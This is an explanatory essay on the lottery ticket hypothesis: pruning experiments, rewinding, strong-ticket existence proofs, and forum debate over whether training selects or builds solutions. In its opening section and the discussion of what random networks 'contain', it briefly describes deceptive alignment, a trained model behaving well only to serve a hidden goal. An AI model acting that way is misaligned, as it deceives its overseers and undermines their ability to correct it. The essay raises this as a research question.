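# The lottery ticket hypothesis and its use in arguments about what neural network training selects for

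## What the hypothesis says and how it was tested

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large neural network, before any training, already contains a much smaller network that could have learned the same task just as well alone. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, based on experiments with small image classifiers. Much of the follow-up work concerns efficiency, since a small network takes less computation to train and run than a large one. But the hypothesis also bears on whether training builds a solution or picks out one that was partly there at the start.

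A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Initialization gives the weights random starting values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes them in many small steps, each computed to reduce the error on a small random batch of training examples. Some readers took the lottery ticket results to suggest that the random starting values already contain many candidate solutions, and that training finds a good one and strengthens it rather than building one out of noise.

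The difference matters to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Many functions fit the same training data equally well, and a learning process's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of them rather than another. One worry is that this bias might favour a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself pursues an objective, perhaps not the one it was trained on. Such a model could behave well in training only because doing so serves its own goal, which is called deceptive alignment. If training selects among candidates present at initialization, it makes sense to ask whether deceptive ones could be among them. How much the lottery ticket experiments can help answer this depends on what they showed and for which networks.

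### The hypothesis and the conjecture

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one entry for each weight. Multiplying the weights by the mask keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero, and what remains is a subnetwork. Write f(x; θ) for a dense network with weights θ, θ₀ for the random initial weights, m for a mask, and m ⊙ θ₀ for the initial weights multiplied entry by entry by the mask. Suppose the dense network, trained with SGD from θ₀, reaches its lowest loss on held-out validation data at step j, with test accuracy a. Now train the subnetwork from m ⊙ θ₀ on the same data, holding the mask fixed, and let j′ and a′ be the corresponding step and accuracy. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which

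j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the dense network. In words, the subnetwork trains at least as fast, ends up at least as accurate, and has far fewer weights. Frankle and Carbin named such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because the random draw happened to give its connections starting values from which they can learn.

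A winning ticket is therefore a mask together with particular initial values, and the same mask with other values may not qualify. It also still needs training. (A stronger hypothesis, about subnetworks that perform well with their random weights untouched, often goes by a similar name.)

The definition doesn't specify what happens when the whole network trains. θ₀ might contain a winning ticket even if dense training reaches its solution another way. Frankle and Carbin separately conjectured that, when the whole network trains, SGD "seeks out and trains" a subset of weights that happened to start with good values. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since a larger network has more subnetworks and so more chances that one of them is a winning ticket. They wrote that they "do not empirically show" this conjecture. The paper's experiments are evidence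 for the hypothesis but don't test the conjecture, which is the basis for viewing training as selection.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Researchers had known for decades that they could prune a trained network, often removing over 90% of its weights with little loss of accuracy. The puzzle was that the sparse networks left over did worse when trained from the start. Frankle and Carbin changed one thing. Instead of giving the pruned network new random weights, they put each surviving weight back to the exact value it had before training. Their main procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, runs as follows:

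1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them, by setting their mask entries to zero.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and continue until it is as sparse as desired.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 0.8ⁿ of the original weights after n rounds, or about 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. The paper's figures for its smallest network are 21.1% and 3.6%, slightly higher because the output layer was pruned at half the rate. Pruning in a single round also finds winning tickets, but pruning over several rounds finds smaller ones.

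The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round requires a full training run. It also identifies the ticket only after training. The ticket's initial values are drawn at random, but its mask comes from repeated training on the data, and Frankle and Carbin suggested that the mask's structure encodes an inductive bias fitted to the task. So even a successful search does not show that anything in the untrained network distinguished the ticket from other subnetworks.

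The first test used LeNet, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It measured learning speed by the step at which validation loss was lowest, when a practitioner would stop training. Tickets learned faster as they shrank to about 21% of the weights, at which size they reached their lowest loss 38% sooner than the full network did. Accuracy peaked at 13.5% of the weights, a little over 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. At 3.6%, speed and accuracy were back to the full network's level, and smaller tickets did worse on both.

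The control experiment matters more than these gains. Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random weights for it, three times per ticket. The reinitialized networks learned more slowly the more they were pruned. Their accuracy fell below the original network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets' accuracy did so only when 2.9% remained. At 21% of the weights, a ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as its reinitialized version and was half a percentage point more accurate. On this network, at least, the mask alone does not explain the winning tickets' performance, and the particular initial values matter a lot.

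Three small convolutional networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, showed larger effects on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At best, tickets reached their lowest validation loss 3.5 times as fast for Conv-2 and Conv-4 and 2.5 times as fast for Conv-6. Test accuracy rose by as much as 3.4, 3.5 and 3.3 points respectively, and all three networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights were left. The control results were less clear than on LeNet, because reinitialized versions of Conv-2 and Conv-4 held steady or even improved at moderate levels of pruning. This suggests that a good mask helps somewhat whatever the starting weights.

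### Trouble with larger networks

The pattern weakened when Frankle and Carbin moved to networks closer to those used in practice. They tried VGG-19, a deep convolutional network with 20 million weights, and a residual network, which has extra connections that let signals skip layers. They labelled the residual network ResNet-18, but it was the smaller ResNet-20. The learning rate sets the size of each SGD step, and both networks normally train on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1. At that rate, iterative pruning found no winning tickets, and the pruned networks did no better than reinitialized ones.

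At a learning rate of 0.01, the earlier pattern returned, but the full networks were less accurate. Learning rate warmup, which starts the rate at zero and raises it gradually, was a compromise. With 10,000 steps of warmup to a rate of 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. For the residual network, warmup to 0.03 produced winning tickets with as little as 11.8% of the weights, but no setting the researchers tried worked at 0.1.

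In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) challenged the importance of the initial weights. They mostly studied structured pruning, which removes whole channels of a network instead of single weights, and found that pruned networks trained from fresh random weights did as well as those that kept their trained weights. When they pruned single weights, this still mostly held on CIFAR but not on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. There, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 74.9% accuracy from fresh weights and 76.1% from its trained ones.

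They then ran the lottery ticket experiment. For VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed in one shot, the ticket reached 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.01, against 92.07% for the reinitialized network. At a learning rate of 0.1, the figures were 93.74% and 93.72%. So the original initialization helped only at the lower learning rate, which gave worse networks overall. Under structured pruning, it did not help at either rate.

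Frankle and Carbin replied that sparsity explained the disagreement. They confirmed that VGG-19 tolerates reinitialization with up to 80% of its weights removed, but beyond that, with warmup, their tickets kept their accuracy and the reinitialized networks did not. Sparsity seems to be only part of the explanation. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports results for VGG-16 pruned to 1.5% of its weights. With warmup, tickets reached 93.2% accuracy and reinitialized networks 90.7%. Without warmup, at the standard learning rate, the figures were 90.9% and 91.0%. Extreme sparsity alone therefore did not make the original initial weights matter, and Liu and colleagues' result at the standard rate still holds.

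### Stability to SGD noise, and rewinding

In the 2020 paper, Frankle and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why the method succeeds in some settings and fails in others. Training remains random after initialization because the examples arrive in random order and the software often crops or flips images at random. They called this randomness SGD noise and asked when it stops affecting where training ends up.

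To test whether a network was stable at training step k, the researchers made two copies of it at that step and trained each to the end with different noise, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of networks with blended weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. They defined instability as the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two endpoints, and counted the network as stable at step k if its instability was below 2%. Further training of a stable network leads to the same connected region of low error whatever the order of the data.

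LeNet was stable from the start. The larger networks were unstable at first. When two copies trained from the same initial weights, the blended networks did no better than random guessing. But they all became stable fairly early in training. Copies made later had fewer training steps left, but that does not explain the change, since ResNet-20 and VGG-16 gave the same result when the copies trained for the full number of steps.

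Frankle and colleagues applied the same test to heavily pruned subnetworks. The table shows the results at standard learning rates. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network and dataset | Full network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from | Accuracy lost when the subnetwork starts from initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | initialization | initialization | 0.1 points |
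| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (about 1.6%) | step 1,000 (about 1.6%) | 2.8 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 points |

Subnetworks reset to initialization matched the full network's accuracy only where they were stable at initialization. This held for LeNet, and for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with the low learning rate or warmup that had been necessary in the 2018 experiments. In the other four settings in the table, the pruned subnetworks were no more accurate than randomly pruned or reinitialized ones.

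Rewinding fixed this by changing step 4 of the pruning procedure, so that the surviving weights return to their values at some step k early in training instead of to θ₀. The subnetworks became stable and began training to full accuracy at nearly the same k. At these sparsities, randomly pruned subnetworks of the larger models became neither stable nor accurate, however late k was. The link between stability and accuracy is a correlation across a handful of image classifiers, and it is strongest at high sparsity. ResNet-20 has enough spare weights that even random pruning does no harm when more than 80% of them remain.

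Rewinding extended the method to ImageNet but narrowed the claim. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling rewound subnetworks winning tickets, since their weights are no longer a random draw, and called them "matching" subnetworks instead. Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) argue in *Find A Winning Sign* that a rewound subnetwork is not at initialization, so a search that needs rewinding has failed to find a winning ticket. The distinction hardly matters for practical pruning, but it matters a great deal for the idea that training picks out something already present. Five epochs is a small part of a ResNet-50 training run, but by then the network has seen every ImageNet training picture five times. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, read the rewinding results as weakening any account of tickets based purely on initialization.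 They describe an interpretation in which early training moves the network into a more stable region that the subnetwork can still reach.

None of this refutes the hypothesis as stated, which is that a suitable mask exists. Iterative pruning is only one way to look for it, and *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) notes that it does not carry over well to larger models, even though tickets should exist there in theory. But other searches have not closed this gap. Several fast methods choose a mask at initialization by scoring each weight, and *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (Arora and Teuscher, 2025) reports that they fall well short of rewinding. On ResNet-20 with 1.44% of its weights, the best of the three methods listed reached 70.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.9% for rewinding. Shuffling the mask within each layer does not lower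 the accuracy of such methods, so they seem to find a good proportion of weights to keep in each layer and nothing specific to the initial weights. Arora and Teuscher's own method, which optimizes the whole mask at once, came close to rewinding at 80.3%, but it too started from weights that had already trained for 3,000 steps.

Oh and colleagues took the mask and the sign (plus or minus) of each surviving weight from a trained sparse network and applied them to a new random initialization. The resulting network trained to nearly the accuracy of the dense network, which suggests that the signs carry much of the useful information. But because the signs came from training, the starting point was not a subnetwork of the random network, so the experiment does not show that the random network contained a ticket.

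### Transformers and language models

Alignment researchers are most interested in transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and early results on them conflicted. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) repeated the ticket experiment on a translation transformer and on ResNet-50, and found that random subnetworks could do about as well as tickets. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, attributed this to one-shot pruning without rewinding. Using repeated pruning and rewinding, they cut a 210-million-weight transformer for English–German translation to a third of its weights and kept 99% of its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality (28.9, down from 29.2).

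Yu and colleagues got that result with rewound weights and a looser standard, under which a ticket only had to beat random subnetworks. When they compared pruning with and without rewinding on a smaller transformer, rewinding helped significantly, though less than repeated pruning did.

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for tickets at initialization in transformers. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues mainly studied networks whose weights are probability distributions, but they also tested ordinary networks, resetting the weights to their original initialization every time. On CIFAR-10 they report winning tickets in a small vision transformer, and a similar pattern in a larger one. Either shuffling the mask or redrawing the initial weights removed the tickets' advantage. So transformers can have winning tickets in the strict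 sense, at least on a small image dataset. But in their convolutional networks, redrawing the weights reduced performance only slightly, much as Liu and colleagues would have predicted.

There is no comparable evidence for large language models. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a winning ticket at random initialization in one, or even a serious attempt to find one. A large part of the reason is probably that the standard procedure would require training the model from scratch many times. Recent papers that apply the lottery vocabulary to language models mostly start from pretrained weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as one of its differences from the original hypothesis. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that, in a pretrained model, a random subset of the weights is enough for later reinforcement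 learning, provided the subset is not too sparse. Pretrained weights come from a very long training run, so these subnetworks reveal little about what the random initial weights contained.

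## Subnetworks that work without any training

A winning ticket still needs training. Under the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well with its random weights unchanged. The solution then seems to be there before training begins, and training would only have to uncover it. Frankle and Carbin did not claim this, but many readers take it to be the lottery ticket hypothesis itself. For example, LessWrong's *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a definition page on a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, describes winning tickets as subnetworks "already present at initialization that approximate the final policy".

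There is now good experimental and mathematical evidence that such subnetworks exist, but it is less clear what it means to say that a random network contains them.

### Masks on untrained weights

The first evidence came from an attempt to explain why winning tickets work. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) repeated iterative magnitude pruning on the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Frankle and Carbin had used, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

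"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" (Zhou et al., 2019) first varied the starting values of the surviving weights by drawing new values, shuffling the old values within each layer, or replacing every value in a layer with plus or minus a single constant. None of these trained as well as the original ticket. But all three did better when each weight kept its original sign, and constants with the original signs did as well as the original values. So on these networks, Frankle and Carbin's reinitialized controls seem to have failed mainly because redrawing the weights scrambled their signs.

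Zhou and colleagues next tested whether the pruned weights are simply unimportant. If they are, freezing them at their initial values should work as well as setting them to zero. It worked significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning. The researchers suspected that magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test this, they zeroed only the pruned weights that had shrunk during training and froze the others at their initial values. This matched ordinary pruning at low levels of pruning and beat it at high levels. The reverse rule, which zeroed the pruned weights that had grown, did worse than freezing every pruned weight at its initial value. They concluded that masking is itself a form of training.

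A mask might improve a network that has had no other training. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance. Applying an ordinary magnitude-pruning mask to the initial weights raised accuracy to nearly 40%. A mask that kept only the weights that ended training large and with the same sign they started with raised it to 79.3%.

Zhou and colleagues then froze the random weights and used SGD to learn the mask directly, by adjusting each weight's probability of being kept. The table gives the best test accuracies for the fully connected MNIST network and for Conv-6 on CIFAR-10. "Rescaled" means they multiplied all the weights in a layer by a common factor to make up for the removed ones.

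| Mask | Weights under the mask | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-and-sign rule | initial random values | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Size-and-sign rule | constants with the initial signs | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Learned by SGD | initial random values | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Learned by SGD | initial random values, rescaled | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Learned by SGD | constants with the initial signs, rescaled | 98.0% | 76.5% |
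| None | trained by SGD | 97.7% | 78.3% |

The forum survey *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives 86% and 41% as the accuracy of a masked random network, but those figures are for networks whose random values had been replaced by constants. Another forum review, *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, calls the untrained subnetworks very poor because their 20% error on MNIST is worse than the 12% of a simple linear classifier. That is fair for masks made by a rule, but learned masks do much better, and the best of them match ordinary training on MNIST.

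### Searching for masks in larger networks

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, stated the strong hypothesis explicitly and gave an intuitive argument for it. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good trained network. With S subnetworks, the chance that none of them qualifies is roughly (1 − q)^S. Although q is tiny, S grows so quickly with the width of the network that this chance approaches zero. (Subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent draws, and this is an intuition and not a proof.)

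Their search method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score. The network runs using only the top-scoring weights in each layer, for instance the top 30%. After each batch, the score s of the connection from neuron u to neuron v changes by

s ← s − η · (∂L/∂I_v) · w · Z_u,

where η is the learning rate, L the loss, I_v the total input to v, w the fixed random weight and Z_u the output of u. The product w · Z_u is what the connection contributes, or would contribute, to v. If that contribution pushes v's input in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises. Excluded connections get the same update, so they can re-enter the subnetwork later. The weights never change.

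On CIFAR-10, a sufficiently wide Conv-6 with half its random weights removed did as well as the same network with trained weights. Widening the random network helped even when the subnetwork stayed the same size, which suggests that having more masks to choose from itself improves results. The best results came from keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the number of possible masks is greatest at 50%.

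The best-known result is on ImageNet, where Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork with 20.6 million weights inside a random Wide ResNet-50. It reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. But its weights were constants with random signs, and with ordinary Gaussian random weights, accuracy was 67.95%. The 73.3% result satisfies their version of the hypothesis, which requires the subnetwork to match a trained network of its own size, but the whole Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained normally.

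Later work has searched for these subnetworks in transformers. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, kept the random weights frozen and trained a gate for each one. On CIFAR-10, they report 76% accuracy for a vision transformer with 10% of its weights and 80% for a Swin transformer, a related design, with half of its weights. They report 87.26% for a fully trained Swin transformer. These are image models, so the results provide little direct evidence about language models.

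### The existence theorems

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof of the strong hypothesis. The proof covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. For any target network with bounded weights, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, have a mask that makes its output nearly the same as the target's on every input up to a fixed size.

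The proof uses the extra depth because two neurons in neighbouring layers share only one connection, which pruning can only keep or delete. It inserts a layer between them, and each neuron in that layer provides a separate path whose effective weight is the product of two random weights. Pruning can then select from many paths. Because a ReLU blocks negative inputs, one path handles positive inputs and a second handles negative ones, using the identity a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

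Malach and colleagues looked for a single path of each kind with almost exactly the right weight. That requires many candidates, since the chance that a random number falls within ε of a target weight shrinks in proportion to ε. The required width was polynomial in the size of the target network, but very large. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about d⁴l² times the width of a target network with width d and depth l.

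They improved on this by letting several paths add up to the target weight. Suppose the candidates are 0.61, −0.42, 0.18, −0.27 and 0.33, and the target weight is 0.37. The closest single candidate is 0.33, an error of 0.04, but keeping the first three gives 0.61 − 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.37 exactly. Since each candidate is either kept or dropped, n candidates offer 2ⁿ sums. In this example, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within 0.045 of one of the 32 sums. George Lueker had earlier proved that about log(1/ε) random candidates are enough to get within ε of every target in the range.

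With this result, Pensia and colleagues proved that a random network of depth 2l only needs to be wider than a target of width d and depth l by a factor proportional to log(dl/min(ε, δ)), where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. For a target of width 1,000 and depth 10, d⁴l² is 10¹⁴, while log(dl) is about 9, ignoring constants and the error terms. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found a logarithmic bound on the number of neurons needed per target weight. They built each weight from pieces of decreasing size, like binary digits, and drew the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero.

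*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. Attention compares "query" and "key" vectors, and the comparison depends only on the product of the two matrices that produce them. Two pruned random matrices can therefore approximate one target matrix without an additional layer. For input dimension d and H attention heads, the random mechanism needs key and value vectors with a dimension of order d log(Hd^(3/2)). The proof also covers whole transformers without normalization layers. Standard language models have these layers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, although nothing about normalization obviously rules out a similar result.

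### What "contains" means

Malach and colleagues concluded that pruning a random network is as powerful as optimizing its weights, and Orseau and colleagues asked whether pruning might be the most important thing gradient descent does. The theorems are sound, but they only weakly support the idea that a random network already contains a solution.

One reason is that they apply to undesirable networks as well as useful ones. Pensia and colleagues showed that a single random network can be pruned into every target network of a given size, subject to a limit on the size of the weights. If one mask turns it into a good dog classifier, another turns it into a network that labels every dog a cat, and another would turn it into a deceptive network of that size. The five numbers above can likewise give nearly opposite weights, depending on which ones are kept. Keeping the first three gives 0.37,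 while keeping −0.42, −0.27 and 0.33 gives −0.36.

The information about the task seems to be in the mask. Zhou and colleagues noted that one could store a masked network as a mask plus the random seed that generated the weights. The seed contains no information about handwritten digits. Pensia and colleagues used a similar argument to derive a lower bound on network size. A network with N weights has only 2^N masks, so N must be at least of order d² log(1/ε) for pruning to approximate every linear map from d inputs to d outputs within ε. This bound holds for any distribution of the random weights.

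Finding the mask also takes a lot of computation. When Pensia and colleagues tested their construction on MNIST, they first trained a network with 397,000 weights, then solved a subset-sum problem for each weight using about 21 random candidates. The resulting pruned network matched the trained network's 97.19% accuracy, but the computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Edge-popup doesn't need a trained target, but it runs SGD on labelled data for 100 epochs, the same number as the ordinary training that Ramanujan and colleagues compared it with. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every data distribution.

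In the same paper, Malach and colleagues also studied pruning that removes only whole neurons from a two-layer network. Each surviving hidden neuron computes exactly what it did in the random network, so this pruning only selects among existing neurons. It is no more powerful than leaving the first layer random and training only the second, a method that cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. Pruning individual weights is much more powerful because it changes what the neurons compute.

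John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a similar objection in a forum discussion. He found it plausible that a random network has neurons that detect edges, but not that it has one that reliably detects dogs. Neurons in a masked subnetwork might detect dogs, but only after the mask has disconnected them from the rest of the network. As *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* also points out, each neuron's output in the full network combines contributions from exponentially many subnetworks, so there may not be any neuron that gives the good subnetwork's output.

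When another commenter suggested that he was overselling the point, Wentworth agreed that he might be and gave an example. A network has many parallel edges between every pair of nodes, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Some subset of these edges adds up to any desired weight. For example, keeping 1/4, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128 gives about 0.37. The mask is the desired weight written in binary. Masking could turn this network into any circuit with the same number of nodes, yet it seems wrong to say that the network had anything useful in it beforehand. The example is close to Orseau and colleagues' proof, so it is hard to dismiss as contrived.

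The commenter replied that real networks need random initial weights, because otherwise the gradients everywhere would be the same. In a random network, each edge belongs to many subcircuits, some good and some bad, and the gradient roughly measures how much the edge contributes to the good ones compared with the bad ones. Wentworth's example does lack this randomness. His nodes all have identical edges, so gradient descent would have no basis for treating one differently from another. Edge-popup depends on this kind of signal. But each signal only indicates which edges to favour, and the search has to combine a very large number of them before the subnetwork can do anything. Ordinary SGD also adjusts weights instead of deleting them, so it need not arrive at the same subnetwork, and *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* counts the untrained masks as weak evidence, at most, that it does.

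## Does training select a subnetwork or build one?

Frankle and Carbin only conjectured that SGD picks out a winning ticket when it trains a whole network, but people discussing AI alignment often mistake this conjecture for the hypothesis itself. Kokotajlo gave an influential summary in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?* (2020), a forum question about whether networks should keep improving as they grow. He wrote that a random network contains a subnetwork "already decent at the task", and that training reinforces it while dampening the others so that they don't interfere. He said he understood the hypothesis only vaguely, and later added a note that the summary was wrong in an important way, or at least went beyond the evidence.

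### The correction

A commenter, Jack R, pointed out that Frankle and Carbin measured a subnetwork's performance only after training it alone, never with its random weights. Daniel Filan agreed. Kokotajlo replied with papers on the strong hypothesis, which do show that some untrained subnetworks perform well, but Filan answered that none of them claims that training reinforces those subnetworks.

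Kokotajlo's best argument that training selects a subnetwork was based on the subnetwork's location. Researchers find a ticket by taking the weights that survive pruning in a trained network and resetting them to their initial values. If the good subnetwork at the end were not the one at the beginning, training would have to destroy the first and build another in exactly the same place. Filan thought training does do this. The gradient for each weight in a ticket depends on the rest of the network, whose weights start at similar sizes, so the ticket's weights need not end up where they would if it trained alone.

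Filan then identified their misunderstanding. The rewound subnetworks in the original paper are easy to train but don't perform well before training. The subnetworks that do perform well before training come from a different search, which doesn't rewind a trained network. So the papers they were discussing did not show a subnetwork that both performed well at the start and was the one ordinary training used. Kokotajlo replied that this completely changed his view.

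Other explanations depend on the same missing step. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives a speculative explanation for why very large networks generalize well, which is that SGD can concentrate on the winning tickets and ignore everything else. The survey notes that this explanation works only if the conjecture is true.

In an appendix, Frankle and Carbin report training the full LeNet on MNIST and measuring how far each weight moved. If the ticket had been close to a finished solution at the start, its weights should have moved less than the others. They tended to move more, and they were more likely to grow in size. This counts against the idea that tickets are nearly trained to begin with. It doesn't show that they play a special role in training, because magnitude pruning keeps the weights that end up largest and, as Frankle and Carbin note, could produce the difference by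 itself.

In the same appendix, pruning the smallest weights before any training gave worse networks than reinitialized tickets did, so starting size is a poor guide to which weights belong in a ticket. Adding random noise with half the standard deviation of the initial weights barely changed a ticket's accuracy. Even with noise at three times that standard deviation, tickets still did better than reinitialized ones. These noise results fit better with a ticket being a good starting point for learning than with it being a fragile, partly formed solution.

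Filan also said he would change his mind if rewinding a trained and pruned network produced a subnetwork that already performed well. He would then find it "pretty convincing" that training had kept that subnetwork. He would still want to compare the weights, which takes some care because two subnetworks can have different weights but compute the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes.

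Zhou and colleagues had in effect already run the first part of this test. Masks derived from trained weights raised the accuracy of their untrained networks above chance, but masks learned directly did much better. So the subnetworks left by training have some ability at initialization, partly because of the mask itself, but deriving masks from trained weights does not find the best untrained subnetworks. No one seems to have done the second part of the test yet, a weight-by-weight comparison of the two kinds of subnetwork.

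In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked what useful information a mask from the end of training gives to a network rewound to near the beginning. In their explanation, setting weights to zero confines SGD to a smaller subspace of possible weights, and a good mask leaves a subspace that passes through a region of low error. The subnetwork therefore doesn't need to perform well at the start, as long as SGD can reach that region from there.

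### Tickets as functions instead of subnetworks

Wentworth's forum post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* tried to repair Kokotajlo's summary. He doubted that a random network contains a dog detector, because the number of possible functions grows so quickly that no network could be large enough to have neurons matching most of them. He allowed that dog detectors are more special than arbitrary functions, but thought they were probably not special enough to change the conclusion.

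His replacement drops subnetworks altogether. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x, and suppose training moves the weights only a short distance Δθ from their initial values θ₀. The trained network is then approximately

F(x) = f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀).

The term ∂f/∂θ lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Initialization fixes these derivatives, and training only chooses Δθ. The parameter tangent space is the set of all functions F that some choice of Δθ gives. To fit the data, training has to find a Δθ that makes F(x) = y for every training example, where y is the correct output. This gives one linear equation per example and one unknown per weight. Large networks often have many more weights than examples, so there are many solutions, and these are Wentworth's lottery tickets.

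A commenter objected that common kinds of example dominate the first gradient, so it can't point towards a solution that also handles rare ones. Wentworth replied that the proposal holds only the derivatives ∂f/∂θ fixed and doesn't assume a single gradient step. SGD still takes many steps to solve the equations, and its direction changes as it fits the common examples.

On this view, a dog detector is present at initialization if some weighted sum of the derivatives detects dogs. This condition is much easier to meet than having a dog-detecting neuron, which makes the idea of a pre-existing solution more believable. But the idea is also less interesting, because the random network supplies a very large set of derivatives and the training data determine how to weight them, much as they determined the mask in the strong hypothesis.

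Wentworth also claimed that SGD effectively picks at random among the functions in the tangent space that fit the training data. He cited work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that SGD arrives at a given function that fits the training data with the probability that a randomly initialized network computes that function, given that the network fits the data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across a range of architectures and datasets, so SGD behaves roughly as if it kept drawing random weights until the network fit the training data.

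A random draw of weights can still favour simple functions, because some functions correspond to many more weight settings than others. Take a unit that outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, and let the possible inputs be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the only training example says that the output for (1, 0) is positive. Three functions fit:

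| Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Output for (1, 1) | Share of the fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | 1/2 |
| positive | negative | positive | 1/4 |
| positive | negative | negative | 1/4 |

The constant function is the simplest and comes up most often, though no step in the procedure selects for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks also have a strong bias towards simple functions that generalize well. However, their comparison is about which functions SGD reaches, so it could hold whether or not training stays in the tangent space.

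### How well the linear approximation holds

A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* suggested testing the proposal by finding the best function in a random network's tangent space and checking whether it is about as good as the result of ordinary training. With squared error, this only requires solving one large system of linear equations, plus a rule for choosing among the solutions. According to a reply, researchers had already done this for infinitely wide networks, and the linear versions generally did worse than the real networks, "but not by a lot". That result is moderately favourable to the proposal, though according to the same reply the tasks were mostly fairly easy ones, on which methods without neural networks already did well.

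The reply also raised what seems to me the more serious objection.

In an infinitely wide network, the functions that individual neurons compute don't change during training, so the infinite-width model can't explain how networks learn features. A single neuron shows this limitation. Suppose f(x) = b · ReLU(x − a), starting from a = 1 and b = 2. For x below 1, the output and its derivatives with respect to a and b are zero, so every function in the tangent space is zero there too. Ordinary training can move a to 0.5, so that the neuron responds to smaller inputs. A wide network can partly compensate by using other neurons that already respond to those inputs, but it is then mixing the features it started with.

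The stability experiments by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation fails for ordinary image classifiers, at least when taken from initialization. If F is linear in Δθ, a network with weights halfway between those of two trained copies outputs the average of their outputs, and averaging two accurate classifiers should normally give another accurate one. But for the larger networks, the halfway network was inaccurate when the copies split at initialization. It was accurate when they split somewhat later in training, so a linear approximation might work better from that point. By then the network has already learned from the data, which weakens the claim that the candidates were there at initialization.

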